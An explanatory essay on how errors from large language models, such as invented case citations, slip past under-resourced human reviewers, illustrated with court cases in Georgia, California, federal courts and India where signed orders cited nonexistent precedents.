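# Gaps in oversight capacity: how AI errors pass through institutions that cannot check them

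## Oversight capacity and how errors get past review

Staff in hospitals, courts, companies and government offices now use large language models (LLMs) to draft letters, summarise records and look things up. LLMs, such as the models behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text to produce text. Their best-known kind of error is the hallucination, which is false content presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Omissions are harder to notice, since a summary can mislead by leaving something out even when every statement in it is true. Asgari and colleagues, whose figures Naito cites in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), checked LLM-written clinical summaries sentence by sentence and found a hallucination rate of 1.47 percent and an omission rate of 3.45 percent. Institutions usually respond to such errors by having a person check the output before it is used in a decision.

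The harm that AI errors do therefore depends on who reviews the output as well as on how often the model errs. If reviewers differ a lot in how well they catch errors, most of the damaging errors may come from the small share of use where the reviewer is hurried, untrained or badly equipped. The model's average error rate would then be a poor guide to where the damage occurs.

### The five parts of oversight capacity

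Oversight capacity is the time, expertise, tools, information and authority that a reviewer has for finding and stopping an error. A shortage of any one of them can be enough to let an error through:

- Time: a clerk with two minutes for a ten-page summary cannot compare it with the file.
- Expertise: a newly trained health worker may not know that a suggested dose is dangerous for a patient with kidney failure.
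- Tools: a person without access to a legal database will struggle to find out whether a cited case exists.
- Information: a supervisor who sees the finished letter but not the patient's chart has nothing to hold it against.
- Authority: a caseworker may spot a wrong benefit calculation and have no power to change it.

The list is close to one in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), which describes "fictional human oversight", where a person is formally in the loop but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. The five parts above leave out incentives because willingness is different from means. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It argues that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge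 of the situation to see what to do, as well as self-control and the right intentions. A reviewer who is bored or in a hurry to clear the queue can have every means of finding an error and still miss it.

Time is the easiest part of oversight capacity to measure. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate at which decisions arrive for approval with the rate at which a person can properly verify them. Review can be real as long as decisions arrive no faster than the person can verify them. Beyond that point, each decision gets less attention, and when the gap is very large, approval becomes a formality. Evidence for this predates LLMs. Frakes and Wasserman, cited by Naito, studied patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours allotted to each application. After promotion, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. Examiners presumably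 do not lose expertise when they are promoted, so the lost hours are the likely cause.

### One letter through a hospital

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread over several people and layers of an organisation, in which somebody monitors a system and somebody can intervene. Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to draft discharge letters, and one letter tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that the ward stopped two days earlier.

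The junior doctor who asked for the draft can stop the error first and with the least effort. That doctor knows the patient, has the chart open and can delete the sentence, but may have a dozen more letters to finish. The senior doctor who signs the letter has more expertise and authority but quite possibly less information, because the letter arrives without the chart and reads well. Once the letter is sent, the patient may remember that a nurse took the tablets away, though it takes some confidence to argue with a hospital letter. A pharmacist who has both the old and the new medicine list might also query it. In a lawsuit, the opposing party is the outside reader and has a much stronger motive to look, since a lawyer gains from finding a false citation in the other side's brief.

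The last check is the audit, or in a court the appeal. By then the patient may have taken the tablets for weeks. An auditor who compares a sample of letters with their charts cannot undo that, but can expose the error and get the hospital to change how it uses the tool. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic and compliance oversight, which work on the system and its rules, often over longer periods. The detection rate, the share of AI errors that review catches before they take effect, depends on the early checks. An AI error that passes all of them and becomes part of a decision, record or treatment is an undetected error, even if an auditor finds it later.

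Several checks in a row can catch most errors. Suppose a junior doctor catches 60 percent of errors, a senior doctor catches half of those left, and a pharmacist catches half of those left after that. Only 10 percent get through. But this result depends on each person checking independently. If the senior doctor signs because the junior doctor has already checked, the second review adds nothing and 20 percent get through, even though the hospital still has three reviewers on record.

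### Counting the errors that get through

For any stream of AI outputs,

undetected errors = uses × error rate × (1 − detection rate).

Naito writes the expected number of errors that review misses as Vp(1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p the probability that an output contains an error, and d the probability that review finds it. As an invented example, suppose a model with a 2 percent error rate produces 100,000 documents. Strong reviewers, who catch 95 percent of errors, check 80,000 of them, and weak reviewers, who catch 30 percent, check the other 20,000.

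| | Documents | AI errors | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong review (95% detection) | 80,000 | 1,600 | 1,520 | 80 |
| Weak review (30% detection) | 20,000 | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| All documents | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,640 | 360 |

A fifth of the uses yields 78 percent of the undetected errors. Average detection is 82 percent, a respectable figure that describes neither group. (Whether a safety test should then aim at the average or at the weak group is a separate argument.)

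Halving the model's error rate would leave 180 undetected errors, while keeping the same model and raising the weak reviewers' detection rate to 95 percent would leave 100. A detection rate of 75 percent would be enough to match the gain from the better model. If the weak group handled less than about 8 percent of the documents, however, halving the error rate would leave fewer errors than raising weak detection to 95 percent. Cost also matters, because a developer can improve a model once for everybody, while somebody has to train and equip reviewers office by office.

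The formula also simplifies, because its three terms change together. Naito points out that people miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, so a more accurate model can lower the detection rate. In the example, halving the error rate would not reduce the number of errors that get past review if average detection fell from 82 to 64 percent. Volume changes too. In Naito's illustration, if AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

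*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of another reason detection can decay. An organisation has an automated checker and decides how much practice to give its human reviewers. A better checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker works, so the organisation lets skill lapse. In the paper's numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent.

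Those numbers are illustrative and come from a model. The closest real observation Gan and Gan report comes from colonoscopy. After several centres introduced AI-assisted detection, their doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 22.4 percent of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4 percent. Changes in patients or effort might explain part of the fall. Still, it suggests that even well-equipped institutions may become worse at review by relying on a good tool.

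### Automation bias

People who are able to check an AI's output may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, describes two forms of it from aviation and monitoring work, in which people overlook problems that the system fails to flag or act on its incorrect advice. A doctor shows the first form by failing to notice that an AI-drafted discharge letter leaves out an allergy, and the second by signing a letter that lists a blood thinner despite half remembering that the ward stopped it.

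Experts also show the bias, and in the research that Gan and Gan review, training and instructions have not prevented it. Its strength seems to depend a good deal on the task. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for instance, specialists gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7 percent of assessments.

Automation bias is hard to distinguish from a lack of capacity. A reviewer without the records or time to check an output can only trust it or refuse it, and trusting a tool that is usually right may be sensible. From outside, this reviewer looks the same as one who has the means to check but has stopped doing so. More time and better records help the first reviewer but may do little for the second.

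### Why recorded errors are a poor guide

Counting known AI errors to see where they cluster would be an unreliable test of the claim, because the counts also depend on how well each institution detects errors. Medicine has long had the same problem. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) describes how the recorded frequency of a disease can change because doctors detect it differently, even when the actual risk stays the same. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found that hospitals with higher quality scores gave more patients preventive treatment against blood clots but also recorded higher clot rates. Hospitals that used more scans recorded more clots.

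A more recent paper, *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026), shows how large the effect might be. It pooled studies of patients on clot-preventing drugs. Recorded clot rates ranged from 5.5 percent where doctors tested only patients with symptoms to 20.7 percent where they scanned patients twice a week. The patients came from different hospitals and countries, so more frequent scanning may not explain the whole difference.

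Records of AI errors have the same distortion, detection bias, because they include only the errors somebody was able to find. In the invented example, both groups of reviewers receive documents with a 2 percent error rate. The strong reviewers log 1,520 errors in 80,000 documents, or 1.9 percent, and the weak reviewers log 120 in 20,000, or 0.6 percent, so the weak offices look three times as safe. If training and tools raised the weak reviewers' detection rate to 95 percent, they would log 380 errors instead of 120, and the number they miss would fall from 280 to 20. A manager who watched only the log would conclude that the offices had become much less safe.

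Errors can go unrecorded even when someone finds them. For HHS OIG's 2025 report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals had recorded cases of harm that its own reviewers had already identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49 percent of the 266 events were absent from the hospitals' systems, and that the inspectors could not tell whether another 16 percent had been recorded. In 46 percent of the missed events, staff had not regarded what happened as harm. These were harms of every sort, with no particular link to AI. The hospitals also had reporting systems and people paid to run them, which a small office that uses a chatbot will often lack.

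Public databases of AI incidents depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported cases and contain too many that involve large English-speaking companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes this dependence in the data behind its own study of 1,901 incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count reflects how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often a use does harm. It also warns against treating missing data as an absence of harm.

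A count of reported errors can therefore mislead in either direction. A low count may mean that the outputs are good or that reviewers miss the errors. A high count from one kind of institution may mean that its reviewers are weak or, as is largely true of courts, that its documents are public and opponents read them closely.

### What would support the claim, and what would count against it

The cleanest test would plant the same known errors in work given to reviewers with different capacity and count how many each group catches. Kasneci and Kasneci propose the detection rate for such seeded errors as an indicator of whether oversight is real, and Naito suggests periodic audits of the same kind. Reviewers' confidence can't replace this measure, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI agent, were often highly confident while they missed silent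 defects. The testers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Where nobody can plant errors, outsiders can check samples from settings with strong and weak oversight with equal care, as the health inspectors did. The results would support the claim if detection fell steeply as capacity fell, and if the weak settings handled enough of the uses that their missed errors made up most of the total.

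Several findings would count against it. Weak settings might hardly use AI, or use it only where little is at stake. The model itself might err more often there, which would make review a smaller part of the explanation. Or strong reviewers might miss about as much as weak ones. There is some evidence for this last possibility. Russinovich and colleagues, cited by Naito, found that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two leading computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably hallucinations. Expert reviewers had passed all of these papers, though anyone with a search engine could have checked the references.

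A defender of the claim will say that those reviewers had no time, and that may well be right. But if every missed error counts as proof that the reviewer lacked something, no evidence could count against the claim. Testing it requires measuring the reviewers' time, expertise, tools, information and authority before counting the errors they missed.

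## American trial courts that signed orders citing invented cases

Court rulings are a good place to start looking for undetected errors because case files usually record who wrote, received and signed each document. In the United States, a judge may hear the argument and then ask a lawyer for one side, often the winner, to draft the ruling. The lawyer sends this proposed order to the judge and the other side, and the judge signs it as is or edits it first. This practice is common in many state courts, according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

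Signing an order drafted by a party's lawyer saves the court a lot of work, but it also removes a check, because the judge can agree with the order without having to find authorities for it. Readers treat a party's brief as an argument. Once a judge signs the same sentences, they become a ruling, and later readers tend to assume that somebody has looked up the cases. If the lawyer took those cases from an LLM without checking them, only the judge's chambers and the opposing lawyer can still catch any that are invented.

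### Shahid v. Esaam

In April 2022 a husband in Georgia filed for divorce and notified his wife by publication, which means printing a notice instead of handing over the papers. The court granted the divorce that July. The wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia recounts that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, answered the wife's request by citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. Two of them were cited in the order denying the request, which Lynch herself seems to have drafted. The judge could have found the problem by looking up either case. The appellate opinion does not explain why the judge did not, or indicate whether the wife's lawyer had noticed anything before the ruling.

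The wife's side noticed the two fictitious cases on appeal, when it was challenging the ruling and had reason to read it closely, and pointed them out in its brief. Lynch's reply ignored the point and added fifteen citations, of which seven were invented and four were irrelevant to the argument. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request for attorney's fees. The appeal judges fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed, vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. They made no finding about who had put the fake cases into the order and could only speculate that AI had produced the brief, so AI is a probable but unconfirmed source of the error.

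The wife had also failed to supply a transcript of the original hearing. Without one, Georgia appeal courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law, but here the judges held that two nonexistent cases were enough to rebut the presumption.

### Payne v. State

Ten weeks after that decision, another Georgia trial judge signed an order citing invented cases, this time in a murder case. A jury had convicted Hannah Payne in December 2023 of killing Kenneth Herring, a motorist she had chased after a collision. Payne asked for a new trial, arguing mainly that her trial lawyer should have requested jury instructions on citizen's arrest and defence of others. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, near Atlanta, opposed the request in a brief of 2 May 2025.

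In an affidavit filed with *Supplemental Brief of Appellee by the District Attorney* (Mosley and Leslie, 2026), Leslie later explained that she had used AI tools alongside ordinary legal research and had not verified the cases they gave her. She was the first person who could have checked the cases, and the one who could have done so most easily. She had more than 22 years of practice, and nothing in the affidavit suggests that she lacked a database to look them up in. Her explanation describes automation bias. She said the tool had returned real, relevant cases along with the false ones, so she assumed that all of it was reliable.

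The trial court held a hearing by video on 6 August, and Leslie filed two more briefs that month, both with citations that did not support her points. The court then told her to draft the order. On 28 August she emailed a 37-page draft to Judge Jewel Scott and the judge's staff attorney, with a copy to Payne's appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman. The staff attorney acknowledged the email eleven minutes later.

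Judge Scott's 33-page order, dated two weeks after the email, carries the note "Reviewed and edited by the Court." Leslie's affidavit lists revisions on more than twenty pages. But Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* compared the two versions and counted the same number of citations in each. Someone in chambers evidently edited and shortened the text, but the false citations remained. The judge and the staff attorney had the expertise to check them and the authority to remove them.

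Fleischman had the draft for the same two weeks, and his client stood to gain from any flaw in it. He later told the Georgia Supreme Court that he sometimes does not read all the cases his opponent cites, and apologised for missing the invented ones.

On appeal, Leslie's brief of 16 December 2025 to the Georgia Supreme Court relied on nine authorities that she later withdrew as inaccurate or unsupported. At least four of them had carried over from her draft order in the trial court.

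The justices noticed the invented cases. After both sides had finished oral argument on 18 March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that the order cited at least five cases that did not exist. She replied that she had prepared an order but that it had been revised, and that she did not believe the citations had been in her version. Two days later the court demanded an explanation of nine citations. The draft that Leslie attached to her answer contains all nine case names.

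| Cases in the signed order | Fault that Leslie admitted |
|---|---|
| *Reynolds v. State* (2019), *Harbuck v. State* (2011), *Jones v. State* (2008), *Hughes v. State* (2008) | The case does not exist |
| *Manzano v. State* (2007), *Durden v. State* (2014), *Lang v. State* (2018) | The quotation is not in the opinion |
| *Nelson v. State* (2008), *Davis v. State* (1998) | The case does not support the point |

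Some of these faults take more work to find than others. Anyone who looked up the first four citations would have found no such cases. A reader has to open the opinions to discover the false quotations, and has to understand both the opinions and the argument to see that *Nelson* and *Davis* do not support it. A rule that only required clerks to confirm that each case exists would have let more than half of the list through, although finding one fake might well have prompted a closer look at the rest.

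Leslie also volunteered that twelve more citations in her trial court briefs did not stand for what she had claimed. Four were in the May brief (*Bryant*, *Rumph*, *Reed* and a different *Davis v. State*), seven in the brief of 8 August (*Martin v. U.S.*, *Prayor*, *Patel*, *Carter*, *Chapman*, *Poole v. Dixon* and *Rumph*), and one in the brief of 19 August (*Mahan*). *Rumph* appears twice, so the twelve citations cover eleven cases, at least eight of which were also in the draft order.

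Even this list, which she compiled under the Georgia Supreme Court's scrutiny, had mistakes. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, decided on 5 May 2026, the justices noted that *Bryant* appears not to exist. They had also found another misused case, *Hamm v. State*, that she had not listed.

The court admonished Leslie and the district attorney's office, and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. She must complete twelve extra hours of legal education, covering ethics, brief writing and the proper use of AI, before she can return. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, agreed with much of this but dissented from the admonishment of the district attorney, Tasha Mosley. Mosley had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. LaGrua wrote that a district attorney has to be able to rely on her staff to work ethically and professionally. The majority answered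 in a footnote that it had admonished the office and not Mosley personally.

The justices also vacated the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither party's lawyers may draft. That ban covers this ruling alone, and in other cases the justices only "strongly encourage" trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, given that a lawyer may have used AI. They sent back Payne's complaint about her trial lawyer without deciding it because, they said, the citations had "sidetracked" it.

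Five weeks later, the Georgia Court of Appeals faced the problem again in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. The plaintiffs' attorneys had drafted an order with at least one hallucinated case, and the trial court had not spotted it, according to the appeals court, as quoted in Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*.

### How far workload explains the failures

Heavy caseloads may well explain why state trial judges don't look up every citation, but neither *Shahid* nor *Payne* establishes this. Neither opinion gives the trial judge's caseload or the time anyone spent on the draft. Judge Scott's chambers had a staff attorney and two weeks, and somebody used part of that time to edit the draft.

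A federal judge in Texas provides better evidence about workload. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose court in Laredo has one of the busiest dockets in the country, as saying she has "scant resources to spare" for finding false AI citations. She wrote this while sanctioning a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case. A heavy docket evidently makes checking harder, though she was still able to deal with this brief.

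Trust would explain the Georgia failures about as well as understaffing would. Fleischman described a habit, not a lack of time. Justice LaGrua thought a district attorney was entitled to rely on her assistants, and a judge may likewise treat a prosecutor as a fellow professional and see no need to check the citations in a draft. If so, hiring more staff would do little to change that.

### The California pet-custody appeal

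In both Georgia cases, the party who had lost under the order citing invented cases got a new decision, but Joan Pablo Torres Campos, a man in San Diego, did not. He wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that had stayed with his former domestic partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. A cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented Munoz for free. The State Bar of California's training materials for lawyers, *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, reprint the appeal court's opinion of 5 March 2026.

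Bonar and Munoz relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent 1984 California Supreme Court decision about emotional well-being in custody disputes. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article that cited it. Bonar also cited *Marriage of Teegarden*, which is a real case but has a different citation and concerns spousal support. The family court decided against Torres in September 2024 and told his lawyer to write up the order. She copied both citations into it without checking them, and the court commissioner hearing the case approved it.

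Torres's side first raised the problem while trying to revive an appeal that the court had dismissed because he had filed no opening brief. Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was genuine, gave further false details about where to find it, and accused the other lawyer of incompetence. When the appeal court ordered her to produce a copy, she admitted that the case did not exist. She said she had assumed that somebody had already checked the citation because it was in the court's official record. The excuse is weak, since Bonar had put the citation there herself, but it does describe how a judge's signature can make an invented case look sound. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) gives this process its name.

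The appeal judges fined Bonar $5,000. They agreed with Torres that a court abuses its discretion when it relies in material part on fictional cases, but they let the order stand because he had forfeited the point. A party who could have objected to an error earlier but didn't loses the right to raise it on appeal, and Torres's own lawyer had drafted the order and never warned the trial court.

There are decent reasons for this rule. A timely objection would have let the commissioner in San Diego correct the order easily. Without the rule, a party could notice a fake case, say nothing, and raise it only if the ruling went badly. Torres's lawyer also had a professional duty to read what she submitted, and the judges did not want to excuse her for neglecting that duty.

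It is unclear how far the rule reaches. The judges called the circumstances highly unusual and put a lot of weight on the fact that Torres's lawyer had written the order. But they also relied on earlier decisions in which a party lost simply by not objecting to the wording of a proposed order. On that broader reading, Fleischman's silence might have kept Payne from getting the new ruling that the Georgia justices gave her.

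The broader reading would demand a lot of a litigant without a lawyer. Someone who knew what "34 Cal.3d 926" means, and suspected that a lawyer's citation might be false, could easily look up *Twigg* on a free website of court opinions and find a criminal case called *People v. Mozingo* instead. *Teegarden* is harder to check, because a search for the name turns up a real case, and only somebody who reads it will see that it has nothing to do with custody of a pet. The litigant would have to do all this before the judge signs the order. It seems fair to expect that of a lawyer who drafts an order. It is much harder to justify taking an appeal away from someone who could not have done it, when the other side introduced the fake case and the judge approved it.

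Torres faced a second obstacle that also tends to hurt people with little money, the lack of a verbatim record of the hearing. He had not prepared an agreed or settled statement of what happened there either, so the judges refused to consider his argument about the proper legal test for pet custody. The Georgia judges in *Shahid* also had no transcript, but they considered the invented cases reason enough to set the order aside.

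Eight days after the decision, the California judges added a passage about a gap in the state's rules. Under a judicial standard in effect since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify its output. The California judges wrote that the standard, on its face, covers only AI use by judges and their staff, so it would not apply when a lawyer cites an invented case in a proposed order. They considered it equally important for courts to verify those citations, and recommended new guidelines or rules.

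### Two federal judges with law clerks

Two federal district judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Xavier Neals in New Jersey, issued orders containing AI errors in 2025 even though each had several lawyers in chambers. This suggests that short staffing may not be the main reason invented law gets into trial court orders. Wingate's order, issued on 20 July, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two orders included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case and invented quotations from defendants.

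Both judges withdrew their orders after litigants pointed out the errors. In October they explained the errors in letters, which the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, made public. The AI material came from their own chambers rather than from a party's draft. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that one of Wingate's law clerks used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise information from the case file. Several lawyers normally review such a draft, but this one went onto the public docket before they had reviewed it. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that Neals's draft had also missed the usual review.

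These cases are evidence against the simple explanation that the errors come from courts with few staff. Wingate had the people and a procedure that might well have caught the mistakes. But the reviewers never saw the drafts, so the cases do not show that strong reviewers overlook such errors. A fair comparison would need the share of orders with invented law in well-staffed and badly staffed courts, which cannot be calculated from a handful of exposed cases.

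Resources probably matter more for the remedy. Legal Insurrection's *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders* (2025) quotes Wingate's new rule that a second law clerk must independently review every draft opinion and order before it reaches the judge. A court with one lawyer on its staff could not follow that rule. It could instead require the lawyer who submits a proposed order to attach every case it cites, taken from an official source, which is the demand that finally got the truth out of Bonar. The source matters because the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case that the *Shahid* opinion discusses, submitted entire judicial opinions that did not exist. Attached copies would expose invented cases and false quotations fairly quickly, but somebody would still have to read *Nelson* and *Davis* to learn that they did not support the prosecutor's argument.

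## Indian tribunals that relied on invented precedents

In the Georgia and California cases, a lawyer cited invented authorities to the judge. In a recent Indian insolvency case, the tribunal seems to have found the invented authorities itself, so neither side could object to them before the ruling. The appellate tribunal then repeated them.

India's National Company Law Tribunal decides whether a company that has not paid its debts must go into insolvency. The losing side can appeal to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal and then to the Supreme Court. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr*, decided on 2 July 2026, Supreme Court Justices Narasimha and Aradhe reviewed the rulings of both tribunals.

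### Six authorities in an insolvency ruling

The bank had lent money to a utility company, and Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loan. After the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed on 28 August 2024, appointed an interim professional and declared a moratorium. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved Essel's liabilities to another company and that the bank had given up the guarantee by leaving it out of a 2017 renewal letter.

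The tribunal had supported its ruling with six authorities, and the Supreme Court looked up each of them.

| Authority as the tribunal cited it | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | No such case |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications* | No such case |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | No such case |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Real case, invented paragraph |
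| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | Real case, invented paragraph |
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The citation belongs to a case between other parties, and the paragraph is invented |

Looking up the citations would have exposed four of the six, including the State Bank citation, which leads to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*. The citations for *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* are correct, but the paragraphs attributed to them are invented and, like the false quotations in *Payne*, can be found only by opening the judgments. The Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* points out that a genuine case name makes such errors harder to detect because readers trust the name.

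The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of these authorities and that the tribunal had obtained them through its own research. The bank had an interest in saying so, but the judgment records no other account and does not identify the AI tool or the person who used it. Singh's senior counsel, Madhavi Divan, called the material "probably AI-generated", and the judges treated it as such.

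When a lawyer cites a case in a brief or a draft order, the other side can look it up before the judge signs. But nobody outside a tribunal sees the cases it finds itself until the ruling appears. If the bank is right, the appeal was therefore the first outside check on the six authorities.

### An appeal that copied the citations

The appellate tribunal dismissed Singh's appeal on 11 September 2025. It relied on clause 8 of the guarantee deed, under which the guarantee survives a merger of the guarantor with another company. That reason did not depend on any precedent, but the tribunal then summarised the first tribunal's reasoning and listed all six authorities, with volume and page numbers, as Supreme Court decisions.

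An appeal like this can test whether a result is right without testing whether the authorities behind it are real. A judge can summarise the lower tribunal's reasoning by copying the case names and numbers without opening any of the judgments. The second tribunal caught none of these errors, and repeating them may have made matters worse, since a later reader would find the same six cases in two rulings and might well take the second as confirmation of the first.

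Appeal judges also tend to follow the parties' arguments, so they have little reason to look up cases that nobody has questioned. Singh's side had argued about the restructuring and the 2017 letter. Divan raised the citations at the start of the Supreme Court hearing. The judgment mentions no earlier objection, although both sides had the ruling from August 2024.

The Supreme Court offered a different explanation, that courts implicitly trust lawyers who cite precedents and that verifying every one would be a hardship. That is true of many cases, but here the appellate tribunal had trusted another tribunal, and the explanation fits badly if no lawyer cited the six authorities.

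In October 2025 a customs officer in Surat, Gujarat, imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown ones. The Gujarat High Court dismissed Gadiya's challenge the following January. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India & Anr* (2026), two Supreme Court of India justices checked the authorities the officer had cited. Some did not exist or had fake citations, and others were real but did not support the officer's points. According to Yadav's *Supreme Court scraps ₹425 crore penalty over fake citations, AI hallucinations*, Gadiya raised the problem before the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether anyone had mentioned it in Gujarat, so the High Court may have had no reason to look.

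### The Vijayawada property suit

The High Court of Andhra Pradesh, a southern state, did look and reached a different conclusion about what to do. The case began with a property suit filed in the city of Vijayawada in 2019. The trial court at first refused to send an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports to the court, but in December 2024 the High Court ordered it to send one. When the report arrived in July 2025, the defendants asked the trial court to strike it out. They said the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had gone without the surveyor the High Court had told him to take.

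A junior civil judge rejected a request on 19 August 2025, citing four rulings. The defendants' lawyer told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that none of them could be found by citation or party name. According to the court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari asked for a report from the trial judge, who replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had cited the rulings in good faith, believing they were genuine. After the High Court asked for the report, she searched the law journals and official databases and found none of the four.

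So she could search official databases, at least by then. She seems not to have known that an AI tool can make up a ruling, a gap in expertise that a short training session could probably close. Heavy workload may have contributed, as the suit was still awaiting trial after six years, which suggests a busy court. But the High Court, in its account of her report, mentions no shortage of time or staff and attributes the mistake to her reliance on the tool.

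In January 2026 Tilhari accepted her explanation and upheld the order. He reasoned that an invented citation does not invalidate an order, but only if the judge stated the law correctly and applied it properly. He then tested the order against two genuine Supreme Court decisions, *Bandhua Mukti Morcha* and *M.P. Rajya Tilhan Utpadak*, under which a commissioner's report is only evidence that the court may accept or reject. The defendants could still challenge the report at trial and cross-examine the commissioner, so in his view the order had not harmed them.

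This review was much better than the one in the insolvency case, because Tilhari traced the citations to their source and worked out the law again from real sources. The defendants still went to the Supreme Court, where Narasimha and Aradhe, the justices who later decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, took up the case on 27 February 2026. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), they said they were concerned with the process, not the decision on the merits. They said that basing a decision on fake judgments "would be a misconduct", not merely an error. They temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report, appointed a senior lawyer, Shyam Divan, to assist them, and asked the government's top law officers and the Bar Council of India to respond by 10 March.

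The Supreme Court does not appear to have published a final ruling in the Vijayawada case. It answered the general question in its July judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* without mentioning the suit. It also described judges' responsibility more mildly, calling it misconduct for an advocate to cite unverified AI-generated precedents but only "a serious lapse" for a judge to rely on fake ones. The Court told the Bar Council to set up a committee and prescribe disciplinary action for lawyers, but gave no similar instruction about judges or tribunal members.

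### Should any invented precedent void a decision?

Under the July rule, a decision is "no decision in the eyes of the law" if it includes even "an iota" of fake or hallucinated material as precedent. A higher court must set it aside whether or not the material affected the result, so Tilhari's question of whether the trial judge got the law right anyway no longer matters.

There is a good case for this rule. Nobody can reliably tell how an invented precedent affected a judge's thinking. A judge who believes the Supreme Court has already settled a point may stop considering opposing arguments, and the written order will not show it. The losing party also had no chance to answer a precedent that does not exist, as the Supreme Court Observer notes. And the rule gives every losing party a strong reason to look up the citations in a judgment, which may catch more invented precedents than telling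 judges to be careful.

The rule also takes little work for a court to apply. In *Gadiya* the justices did not have to decide anything about diamonds. They set aside both the penalty and the High Court's ruling, sent the case to a different officer of the same rank, and left any discipline of the first officer to the customs authorities.

The harm falls mostly on the parties. Jammu and Kashmir Bank lost an order it had held for 22 months because of citations it says it had nothing to do with, and it now has to argue the same application again. If the appellate tribunal read clause 8 correctly, the rehearing may well produce the same result. The Supreme Court expressed no view on that. It asked the first tribunal to decide the application preferably within two weeks, and ordered the parties to leave things as they were until then. The short deadline limits the delay, but it also gives the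 tribunal that made the mistake less time to check its authorities. Unlike in *Gadiya*, the Court did not ask for a different decision-maker.

In Vijayawada there was even less to gain from starting again. The trial judge had only refused to exclude a piece of evidence before trial, and the defendants could still raise every objection to it. The February order stopped the trial court from using a survey that had taken years to obtain.

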